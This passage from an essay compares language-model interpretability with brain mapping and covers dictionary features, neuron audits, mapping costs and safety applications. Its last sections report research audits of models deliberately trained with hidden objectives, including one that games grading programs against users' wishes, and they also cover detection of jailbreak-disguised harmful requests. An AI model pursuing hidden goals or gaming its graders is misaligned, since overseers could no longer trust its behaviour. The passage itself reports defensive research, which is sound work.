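Many researchers nevertheless hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features, and dictionaries grew quickly in 2024. Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released more than 400 dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Size was a misleading measure, because about 65 percent of the features in Anthropic's largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or word fragments), leaving about 12 million that did.

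### Whether dictionaries agree with one another

Leask and colleagues tested this hope directly by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the small model GPT-2. A feature that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction carried information that dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

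Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features produced 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. The error was still falling at the largest size tested, so there was no sign of a size at which a dictionary would be complete.

Researchers trained a second SAE on the larger dictionaries' features to test whether those features were basic units. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time.

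That is far above the 20 percent expected from guessing, but the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation among the features, so an Einstein feature could still contain something specific to Einstein. The experiment shows that many features share parts, but it is weaker evidence that they contain nothing else. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit the task.

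A dictionary's features also depend on the random numbers it starts from. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two SAEs with 131,000 features each on the same activity in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Just 30 percent of the features appeared in both. SAEs that used an older method had more features in common.

The overlap can be much smaller in larger dictionaries. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the test on transcoders, which are related to SAEs and used for attribution graphs. They counted a feature as shared if a feature from the second run closely matched it in both what activated it and what it added to the model's state.

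| Features in the transcoder | Shared with a second run | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% |

The layer they studied has 20,480 neuron directions if positive and negative activations count separately, close to the number of shared features in the largest transcoder. About half of those shared features matched a single neuron. Many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting points. This seems to count against large dictionaries, but the result depends partly on how the transcoder was trained. In another kind of transcoder, most active features did move, and a substantial number that matched no neuron reappeared in a second run.

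Even a feature that reappears can fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. David Chanin and colleagues studied features for a word's first letter and found one for "starts with S" that did not activate on the word "short". They called this absorption, and it results from the same penalty that produces splitting. Because "short" always starts with S, a feature for that word can include the S direction and avoid the penalty for activating a second feature. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who uses features as alarms, because a feature labelled "deception" could fail to activate on a particular case of deception that has its own feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not see absorption in their transcoders under ordinary training, so it may not affect every kind of dictionary.

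Changing what an SAE reconstructs also changes its features. An ordinary SAE reconstructs activity one token at a time, but a team reporting in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) trained one on the average activity over a whole turn of conversation. In an exchange where a model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9, the ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the other SAE's concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model used as a judge rated the second kind of features the better description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But the ordinary features were better for picking out the right turn from ten, with 95 percent accuracy against 74. Both sets are useful descriptions, so it would be strange to call either one the definitive list of the model's parts.

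### The dispute over neurons

Using a model's own neurons avoids most of these problems, because there is no dictionary to train and so no size or random seed to choose. Researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In a 2023 study of a small model, Anthropic's rater could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron, and an OpenAI project, also in 2023, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

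Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project, now estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of one neuron. Another 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits.

Better tools and newer models explain some of the change since 2023, but Cammarata also counts differently, treating a neuron's related responses as one job. In Cammarata's account, a neuron gains these responses during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily call these separate jobs. The percentage also depends on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds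 weakly to steam engines and other voyages. Cammarata discusses these choices and warns against taking the number as precise, but they leave a lot of room for judgement about what counts as one job.

Commercial interests matter here too. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company.

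Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, ran more formal tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they were studying, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Given a description, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

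That last test is the most convincing, because it uses inputs that the researchers hadn't seen. The 95 percent is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a description that mentioned only Colorado would separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded to all mountain states. Comparing them with passages about Utah would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also make a more cautious claim than Cammarata about neurons overall. They write that a majority have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, and that some do mix concepts.

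Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1 percent or less, for cases where a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once, is based only on what the neuron adds to the model's state, not on what made it fire. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. Judged by those inputs, it has two unrelated functions, but it adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle.

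Shone and Dunlap's figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 percent, because a neuron could add one concept in one sentence, be useful for an unrelated reason in another, and still pass their test. They read each neuron's contribution with the J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced. The J-lens estimates which words a pattern of activity makes a model more likely to say, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. It also works only for concepts that fit in a single token, so a contribution that no single word describes could be missing from the count.

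### What the critics found

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed reply to the sparsity result. Tigges and colleagues' model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, while one shared block always runs. They left the shared block untouched. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. A better way of ranking the neurons would reduce this to 12 percent for the same rise in error.

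In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens had already been sorted between blocks. The reply also reports tests of 23 models, in which larger ones generally needed more neurons per token, which affects how fast researchers can map them.

These are good corrections to the sparsity figure, but they don't address Cammarata's 90 percent estimate, because a model could use many neurons for every word even if each neuron had a single clear job. The critics plan a separate labelling study to test that estimate.

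*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the more basic objection that interpretability is supposed to explain surprising behaviour, so descriptions need testing on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A description should also help people predict what the model will do better than they could from the prompt alone. Neurons that seem easy to describe on ordinary web pages may be harder to describe on inputs like these.

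There are also direct counterexamples. *DUNE* (2026) describes neurons in a small Gemma model that are hard to summarise, including one that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. An automated test gave that neuron's description a score of 0.93 out of 1, so a high score doesn't rule out that a neuron responds to a mixture of things.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) started with a language model built so that only a few neurons fire at once and each has a clear meaning. When the researchers trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons. This is good evidence that a dense layer can do a job while its neurons remain unreadable, but weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because a layer trained to copy another may be organised differently from one that learns from text.

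*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that both sides could be partly right. On this view, a model compresses many concepts into the running internal state that all its layers share, because space is scarce there, but not into its MLP neurons, where overlapping concepts would interfere too much with the computation. Dictionaries could still be useful for the shared state even if neurons are good units inside the layers.

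All this evidence comes from studying one trained model at a time. Schlegel's rule for fly cells would require a neuron to have a recognisable partner in a separately trained copy of the model. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for such partners across five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a partner that consistently activated on the same inputs. These were small, older models, and comparing only the strongest activations might reveal more matches. But if a similar figure holds for current models, developers would have to catalogue neurons anew for each model they trained, even if every neuron had a single function.

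### Four tests compared

| Test | Cell types | Dictionary features | Artificial neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the entries come back? | Broad types do, but about a third of one fly map's types did not | Mostly not when the random seed changes | Always in the same model, but rarely in retrained copies of GPT-2 |
| Do different methods agree? | On families, but less on fine clusters | They vary with dictionary size and with what the SAE reconstructs | Partly, since inputs and outputs can suggest different labels |
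| Do they predict new data? | Yes, as in the fly vision model, which needed its detailed types | Partly, as when they identify a turn of conversation | Yes for strong activations, though unusual text needs more tests |
| Does changing one have the expected effect? | Often, where genetic tools can reach the type | Sometimes, and best where features match neurons | Often, for small groups of neurons |

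The causal test matters most to people who want to control a model. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that SAEs often do poorly in such tests. In its experiments, features built from small sets of neurons that tend to be active together steered three families of models better than SAE features did.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the causal effects of transcoders also depend heavily on features that match neurons. They compared how the outputs of each transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in input, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. The full transcoder scored about 0.3, the features that match neurons scored about the same alone, and the other features together scored only 0.05. In a model that adds numbers, removing the contributions of features that match known arithmetic neurons cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

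But Shabalin and Piotrowski also found concepts that individual neurons don't represent cleanly. Transcoders had separate features for many two-word phrases, but almost no single neuron was dedicated to one. When a Gemma model translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had other functions too. A transcoder feature that combined a few neurons represented the colour much more clearly. This feature may be only a convenient summary, and the researchers are unsure whether the model really represents such concepts as units.

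Small groups of neurons may be a better unit than either. Arora and colleagues used a circuit of about 100 neurons to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for such groups without deciding beforehand what they should do, then tested whether each was necessary and sufficient. A group is necessary if removing it substantially changes the model's prediction, and sufficient if the prediction survives removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers. In one case, six neurons, together with four that are always active, were nearly sufficient across six layers.

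These groups are usefully similar to cell types because we don't have to assume that each member has its own meaning. But the search left many prompts unexplained. Some of the computations behind them may involve too many neurons to form a small group, and the method may have missed others.

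## Whether mapping can keep pace with the system being mapped

Even if researchers agreed on the right units, a map would be useful only if they could finish it while the system still mattered. A mouse brain at least stays the same size while people map it, but language models keep growing, and developers replace them within months.

### How much faster connectomics has become

Jain and Lichtman calculate that by 2021 researchers could map a worm 40 times faster than the first one was mapped, assuming the first map took a decade. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, say it took 16 years, which would make the speed-up 64-fold. Mapping speed therefore doubled five or six times in 35 years, or once every six or seven years.

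Progress looks faster if we count mapped neurons instead of mapped animals. The first worm map covered 20 to 30 neurons a year. Proofreaders at FlyWire started on the female fly brain in 2019 and published its 139,255 neurons in October 2024, which is about 28,000 a year. By this measure, output has doubled roughly every four years, though some of that growth reflects FlyWire's much larger workforce rather than greater efficiency. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost per neuron has also fallen, from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish, after adjusting for inflation.

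Mapping a whole mouse brain is a much bigger job. IARPA announced MICrONS in 2015, and the first public map of its cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain, came out in 2021. If that volume took about seven years, the whole brain would take 500 × 7 = 3,500 years at the same pace. Finishing in ten years would require a 350-fold speed-up, or between eight and nine doublings. If speed kept doubling every four to seven years, reaching that pace would take roughly 30 to 60 years.

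This calculation is rough. It assumes that every block would take seven years, but later blocks could go faster, because the MICrONS teams spent much of that time developing methods and a funder could buy more microscopes. It also counts the block as finished, when fewer than 2 percent of its neurons had proofread axons by September 2024, so completing each block would take longer than the calculation assumes.

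### What a whole mouse brain would cost

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommends aiming for a complete mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years. It estimates that proofreading it manually could take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, or 10,000 people working for a decade. The editing rates that Bae and colleagues report for the MICrONS block imply at least 150,000 person-years.

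Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts Wellcome's figures into a budget:

- Imaging: $300 million over five years.
- Aligning the images and tracing the cells: $400 million a year for two years.
- Proofreading: $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years.

The figures in the last line add up to $14 billion to $30 billion, but Payne gives a total of $7 billion to $21 billion. Payne also puts proofreading at more than 95 percent of the cost. By these figures it could be anywhere from 86 to 96 percent, which is still most of the budget. Payne's employer, the non-profit E11 Bio, is developing a method meant to avoid most proofreading, so it benefits if the conventional method looks expensive.

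Wellcome's 100,000 person-years already looks out of date. Google's PATHFINDER software joins traced fragments into whole neurons, and Januszewski and Rieger improved it by generating artificial axons for it to learn from. They trained the generator on 1,795 verified mouse axons, and experts could not tell its output from real fragments. When artificial axons made up a tenth of PATHFINDER's training data, it made 4.4 percent fewer errors, which they calculate would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the total before this improvement was about

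157 / 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years

That is about one twenty-eighth of Wellcome's estimate. At the cost per person-year that Payne's total implies, it would cost between $250 million and $750 million, similar to the cost of imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that the latest software cuts proofreading costs to about the level of imaging costs. These estimates extrapolate from small pieces of cortex, and nobody has yet tested them on axons that cross a whole brain. Januszewski and Rieger still call proofreading the most time-consuming step.

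Much of this progress depends on earlier manual work. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proposes training software on the corrections people made to earlier maps. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) released 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps for the same purpose. Each hour of proofreading can therefore make later hours more productive, and a count of finished neurons does not include that gain.

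Light microscopes may reduce costs further. Researchers can make tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its finest fibres. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) uses this technique to trace circuits and label particular molecules in the same sample. E11 Bio's version, PRISM, also makes each neuron produce a random combination of 18 protein tags, so software can recognise broken pieces of the same cell. Eighteen tags allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so on average about 270 would share each combination. Shared combinations matter only where two cells with the same tags run close together, but a whole brain would probably need more tags.

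Payne predicted in December 2024 that PRISM could produce a mouse connectome within five years, with the volume it can image growing about tenfold each year. That rate is more than three doublings a year, whereas each doubling in the field has taken four to seven years. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne expect the cost of a mouse connectome to fall closer to $30 million, or about 43 cents a neuron. New methods sometimes break a trend, as sequencing machines did in genomics, but PRISM started from a pilot study of part of one brain region.

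Compression makes storage a smaller problem than the size of the raw data suggests. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of a mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes) and report that new compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold. At that maximum, the compressed images would take up about eight petabytes, four times the size of the MICrONS images.

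### How fast recordings have grown

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) concludes that their main prediction, that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, has largely held.

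Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson had updated the figure to six years, and then to between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. The post's model gives 3.6 years for electrodes and a little under two years for imaging. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of curve, since a model that allows growth to accelerate gives a shorter doubling time for recent years.

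Researchers can now image about a million neurons in mouse cortex. Recording all 70 million in the mouse brain would take about six more doublings, or 12 years at the fastest of these rates and 45 at the slowest. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of two decades to a century. These estimates all depend on growth continuing, but light scatters in living tissue and probes damage it. Researchers make wiring maps from dead tissue, which they can slice as slowly as they like, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete wiring maps of mammalian brains long before complete recordings.

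Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. Stevenson and Kording tested how well the activity of other recorded neurons predicts when a given neuron will fire, and found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded. Going from 1,000 neurons to 2,000 therefore improved accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200.

### When the system grows too

For a language model, coverage depends on two rates. If the number of mapped units doubles every *T*m years and the number of units in the latest model doubles every *T*s years, the share that researchers have mapped after *t* years is

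*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*m − *t*/*T*s)

where *C*₀ is the share at the start. The formula applies until coverage reaches 100 percent. A brain does not grow, so the second term disappears and coverage can only rise.

Suppose researchers start with 3 percent coverage, the upper estimate for Anthropic's map of Claude 3 Sonnet. If the number of mapped units doubles every year and models double in size every two years, coverage after four years is 3 × 2² = 12 percent, and the map is complete after about ten years. If the rates are swapped, coverage falls to 3 × 2⁻² = 0.75 percent in four years even though the number of mapped units quadruples, so that number alone is a misleading measure of progress.

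Outsiders can't easily work out which case applies to the leading models, because developers mostly keep their models' sizes secret. A developer could work this out for its own models, at least for neurons, which it can count exactly.

Cost is unlikely to limit how many features can be given a basic description. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with one language model or $8,500 with a better one, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the new prices, describing a billion features would cost between about $900,000 and $6 million, which a leading developer could easily afford.

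Dictionaries are a heavier burden, because researchers have to train them before they can describe anything. Each feature needs one list of numbers to detect it and another to write it back, and both are as long as the model's internal state. If that state has 5,000 numbers, a dictionary of 34 million features has

2 × 5,000 × 34,000,000 = 340 billion weights

A model with an internal state of that size might have about 30 billion weights. Only a few features are active at a time, so training doesn't have to use every weight in the dictionary at every step. But the dictionary is still more than ten times as large as the model, and it covers only one place in the network. Researchers who use neurons instead of features don't need to train a dictionary.

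### More neurons for every word

Even with a finished catalogue, people would still have to explain particular outputs, and this seems to get harder as models grow. In November 2026, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (weights). The researchers counted how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9 percent, the rise Tigges and colleagues had reported.

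In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, followed the same pattern. The last column below shows each rise as an average rate.

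| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

At one minute per neuron, a person working full-time would need about six weeks to go through the neurons that the smallest Gemma model uses for one token, and more than two years for the largest model. No team could go through the neurons used for even one sentence by hand.

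The rates differ too much between families for size to be the only cause, and a developer might be able to choose a design that keeps the number down. Part of the rise may also come from the test. Larger models start with smaller errors, so a limit of a 2.9 percent increase allows them less additional error in absolute terms.

The count also includes every neuron that helps with any part of the prediction, such as grammar, topic and style. Explaining one specific choice can take far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues' verb circuit, for example, has about 100. The growing numbers are therefore a bigger problem for people who want to explain everything a model does than for people who want to answer a specific question.

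### AI agents as mappers

Connectomics became practical when software took over the tracing, and interpretability researchers are automating their work in a similar way. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that most of its automatic explanations scored poorly and that the technique worked worse on larger models, but also that more capable models wrote better explanations. This gives interpretability an advantage that brain mapping lacks, because the progress that makes models harder to map also makes them better at mapping other models. Mapping could keep pace if that ability improves faster than models become harder to describe.

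Progress since then has been quick:

- In 2024 Choi, Huang and colleagues, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described every neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a model of the same size that they had trained for the job, and its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated tests.
- *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents. They sort the texts that activate a neuron into groups by meaning, describe each group, and revise the descriptions after comparing them with the neuron's measured activity.
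- In November 2026 Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its public website, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community.

In interpretability, as in connectomics, checking the results has become the expensive step. Neuronpedia (2026) notes that descriptions from the best models can be costly and scoring them costs even more. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five cheaper ways to score descriptions. One of them changes a feature and tests whether the description fits the effect on the model's output. This method explains some features that the usual tests miss.

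Tigges and colleagues also test descriptions against what a neuron does in the model. A judge model reads the description and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. They then switch the neuron off, put the predicted values in its place, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. For strong activations, the predictions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This is a better test than telling a neuron's texts from random ones, because a vague description will get the strengths wrong. The result is weaker evidence about moderate activations, but this may not matter much on ordinary text, because Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top 3 percent and bottom 3 percent of their range.

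Automated proofreading has an independent standard, since anyone can return to the images and see whether two fragments join. Neuron descriptions have no such answer key. If one language model writes a description and a similar one judges it, both may make the same mistake. People can catch some of these mistakes by checking a random sample, and the size of the sample hardly depends on the size of the map. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95 percent confidence, they need about

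*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96/*e*)²

descriptions. If about 10 percent are wrong and the margin is 2 percentage points, *n* is about 860, whether the model has a hundred thousand neurons or a hundred million.

Checking a sample of 860 descriptions would tell developers how far to trust the map as a whole, but not which entries are wrong. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so an error rate of 10 percent would leave about 130,000 wrong descriptions. Most of these errors would probably be harmless, but the sample would be very unlikely to include any particular one that matters.

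### Whether a map survives the next version

The coverage formula assumes that researchers keep what they have already mapped. That is mostly true of flies, whose cell types largely recur from one animal to the next. For language models, it depends on how the developer makes the next version. If the new model has *g* times as many units, and a share *r* of the old entries still apply, coverage on release day is

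*C*(new) = *r* × *C*(old) / *g*

When a developer trains a new model from scratch, *r* could be very small. Gurnee and colleagues found a range for GPT-2 with a top value of 5 percent. If *r* is 5 percent and the new model is twice as large, even a complete map of the old model would cover only 2.5 percent of the new one. Adding coverage gradually over many years would then no longer help. Researchers would have to finish mapping each model before it is retired, and safety teams would want the map before release.

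Further training of an existing model should preserve much more. The number of neurons stays the same, and each starts with its old weights, so many probably keep their old functions. But a few neurons with new functions could account for most of a change in behaviour, so a high *r* would not make the old map safe to rely on.

Developers can measure *r* directly by taking a random sample of old descriptions, running the same tests on the corresponding neurons in the new model, and counting how many descriptions still pass. They could then send their agents first to the neurons whose descriptions failed and to those whose weights changed most. This would take far less work than mapping the model again and would show which parts of the model the new training had affected.

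## What maps of language models have done for AI safety

A map that goes out of date with the next model is still worth making if it helps someone find or fix a problem in the current one. Interpretability's advocates promised a great deal of such help, and Amodei set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The results so far fall well short of that, though some are useful.

### The main catalogues

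Four organisations have made many of the largest maps. Anthropic mostly studies its own Claude models, whose weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same models. The other three work on models that anyone can download.

| Map | Model | What it covers | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dictionaries, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million features at one place in the network | Anthropic |
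| Anthropic's attribution graphs, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Links among 30 million features, one prompt at a time | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 | More than 400 dictionaries | Anyone |
| Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3 | Dictionaries and transcoders for models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Anyone |
| Transluce's neuron descriptions, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All 458,752 MLP neurons | Anyone |
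| Goodfire's neuron atlas, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neurons, with descriptions written by AI agents | Anyone |

To make its Gemma Scope 2 catalogue, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly 55 times the size of the MICrONS images. It released the catalogue in December 2025, the same month that its interpretability team announced it was no longer trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, traced circuits directly on neurons (Arora and colleagues).

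Like the Human Brain Project's user statistics, these numbers don't show what anyone has learned from the resource.

### Reading an attribution graph

Attribution graphs come closest to explaining why a model did something. Software calculates the links and prunes the weak ones, but interpreting what remains is slow. Someone has to read the texts that activate each remaining feature, group features that do similar jobs into "supernodes", and work out what the supernodes do together. They then change some of the features in the original model to test the explanation.

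*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that Anthropic's researchers gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, a satisfying explanation takes about twelve hours of work. The researchers themselves judged what counted as satisfying, and they warned that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

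Long prompts are hard to analyze even with software. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to assess whether code written by a small Gemma model is correct. Its pipeline keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. An AI agent that works for hours may read and write thousands of times as much text, and safety teams increasingly need to explain what such agents do.

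Since early 2025, researchers have improved several parts of the process:

- Anthropic's researchers have extended the graphs to show which features cause a model's attention to move information, which the original graphs left out.
- Open software now lets other groups make graphs for public models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a library for training the necessary transcoders at larger scale.
- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically, to reduce the labour of labelling supernodes.
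- Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits don't need a transcoder at all, so nobody has to train one first or worry about whether it imitates the model faithfully.

People still do much of the interpretation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies circuit tracing to models that take both images and text and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

Researchers have also become stricter about what would refute an explanation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied whether language models plan rhyming words. They required evidence that the model represents the word before writing it and that this representation affects what it writes. A graph that merely contained a feature for the right word would satisfy only the first condition.

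A graph covers a single prompt, so even thousands of graphs would not describe the whole model. The natural way to describe it is to calculate the weight between every pair of features, because weights stay the same for all prompts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why these weights can be misleading. All the features in a model share a limited space, so two unrelated features can still have a large weight between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A wiring diagram based on the weights would therefore include large connections that do nothing useful.

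In August 2026, Turner and colleagues scored each weight in a one-layer model by how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps. They used a one-layer model because nobody had previously been able to identify specific interference weights in a trained transformer. Researchers were therefore still a long way from a complete, readable account of a leading model.

### Detecting harmful requests

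In March 2025, Google DeepMind published the best-known test of whether dictionaries are useful in practice. The team wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguise a request with a jailbreak. It trained several types of classifier on the same labelled prompts, then tested them on both similar and unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

| What the classifier used | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
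|---|---|---|
| The model's raw activity (a linear probe) | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| A single SAE feature | Poor, even on the training prompts | Poor |
| About 20 SAE features | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. This probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts too, which suggests the SAE had discarded some of the information needed to recognise harm. Using more of the SAE's features, or choosing them better, would not recover that information.

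Other results mostly agree. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features on 113 classification datasets, and made the task harder by giving the classifiers few examples or wrong labels. A good list of concepts ought to help in these conditions, but the features gave no consistent advantage. Anthropic's 2024 results were more positive. Classifiers built from features could compete with those built from raw activity at detecting questions about biological weapons, and did better in a few situations. But Anthropic still called raw activity a strong baseline, and thought it might be the better choice where performance mattered most.

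This is a hard test for a catalogue, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had examples of it. SAEs are better at suggesting explanations nobody expected, and Nanda calls them "pretty great" for this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. For example, in a study Anthropic published in November 2025, a model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions fell from 100 to 48.1 percent when the researchers gave the questions a harmful framing. Adjusting one feature related to refusal restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the model still had the information it needed to answer but something like a refusal was interfering.

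A catalogue should also be more useful when nobody has labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap tested this in November 2026 with the neurons of several open models. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a given kind of harm, using each neuron's description, the passages that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to output. The chosen neurons served as detectors without further training. These detectors generally identified harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

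Neurons are a reasonable first choice for detecting a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of. This advantage may not last, because a developer can now ask a language model to write a thousand examples and train a classifier on them the same day. Neurons did better at steering the model than at detecting harm. When Shone and Dunlap added a neuron's contribution to the model's internal state, it steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

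### Finding a hidden objective

Amodei's "brain scan" would have to find problems nobody has described in advance, so audits of deliberately flawed models are a more relevant test. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the programs that grade language models, including things users would not want. Four teams had three days to discover the flaw. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed.

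The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Three successes and one failure would be very little evidence even if the teams had differed in only one respect.

Later audits use AI agents, which can repeat the same investigation many times with different tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and gave an agent tools for finding them. Tools that inspect a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used another language model to generate varied questions. Some tools that scored well in isolation did not help the agent, so such scores are a poor guide to a tool's value in an audit.

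Interpretability did better in a test by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences instead of choosing features from a list. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, *V*, learns to turn a piece of activity *x* into text, and the other, *R*, learns to turn the text back into activity. The researchers train them together to make the difference between

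*x* and *R*(*V*(*x*))

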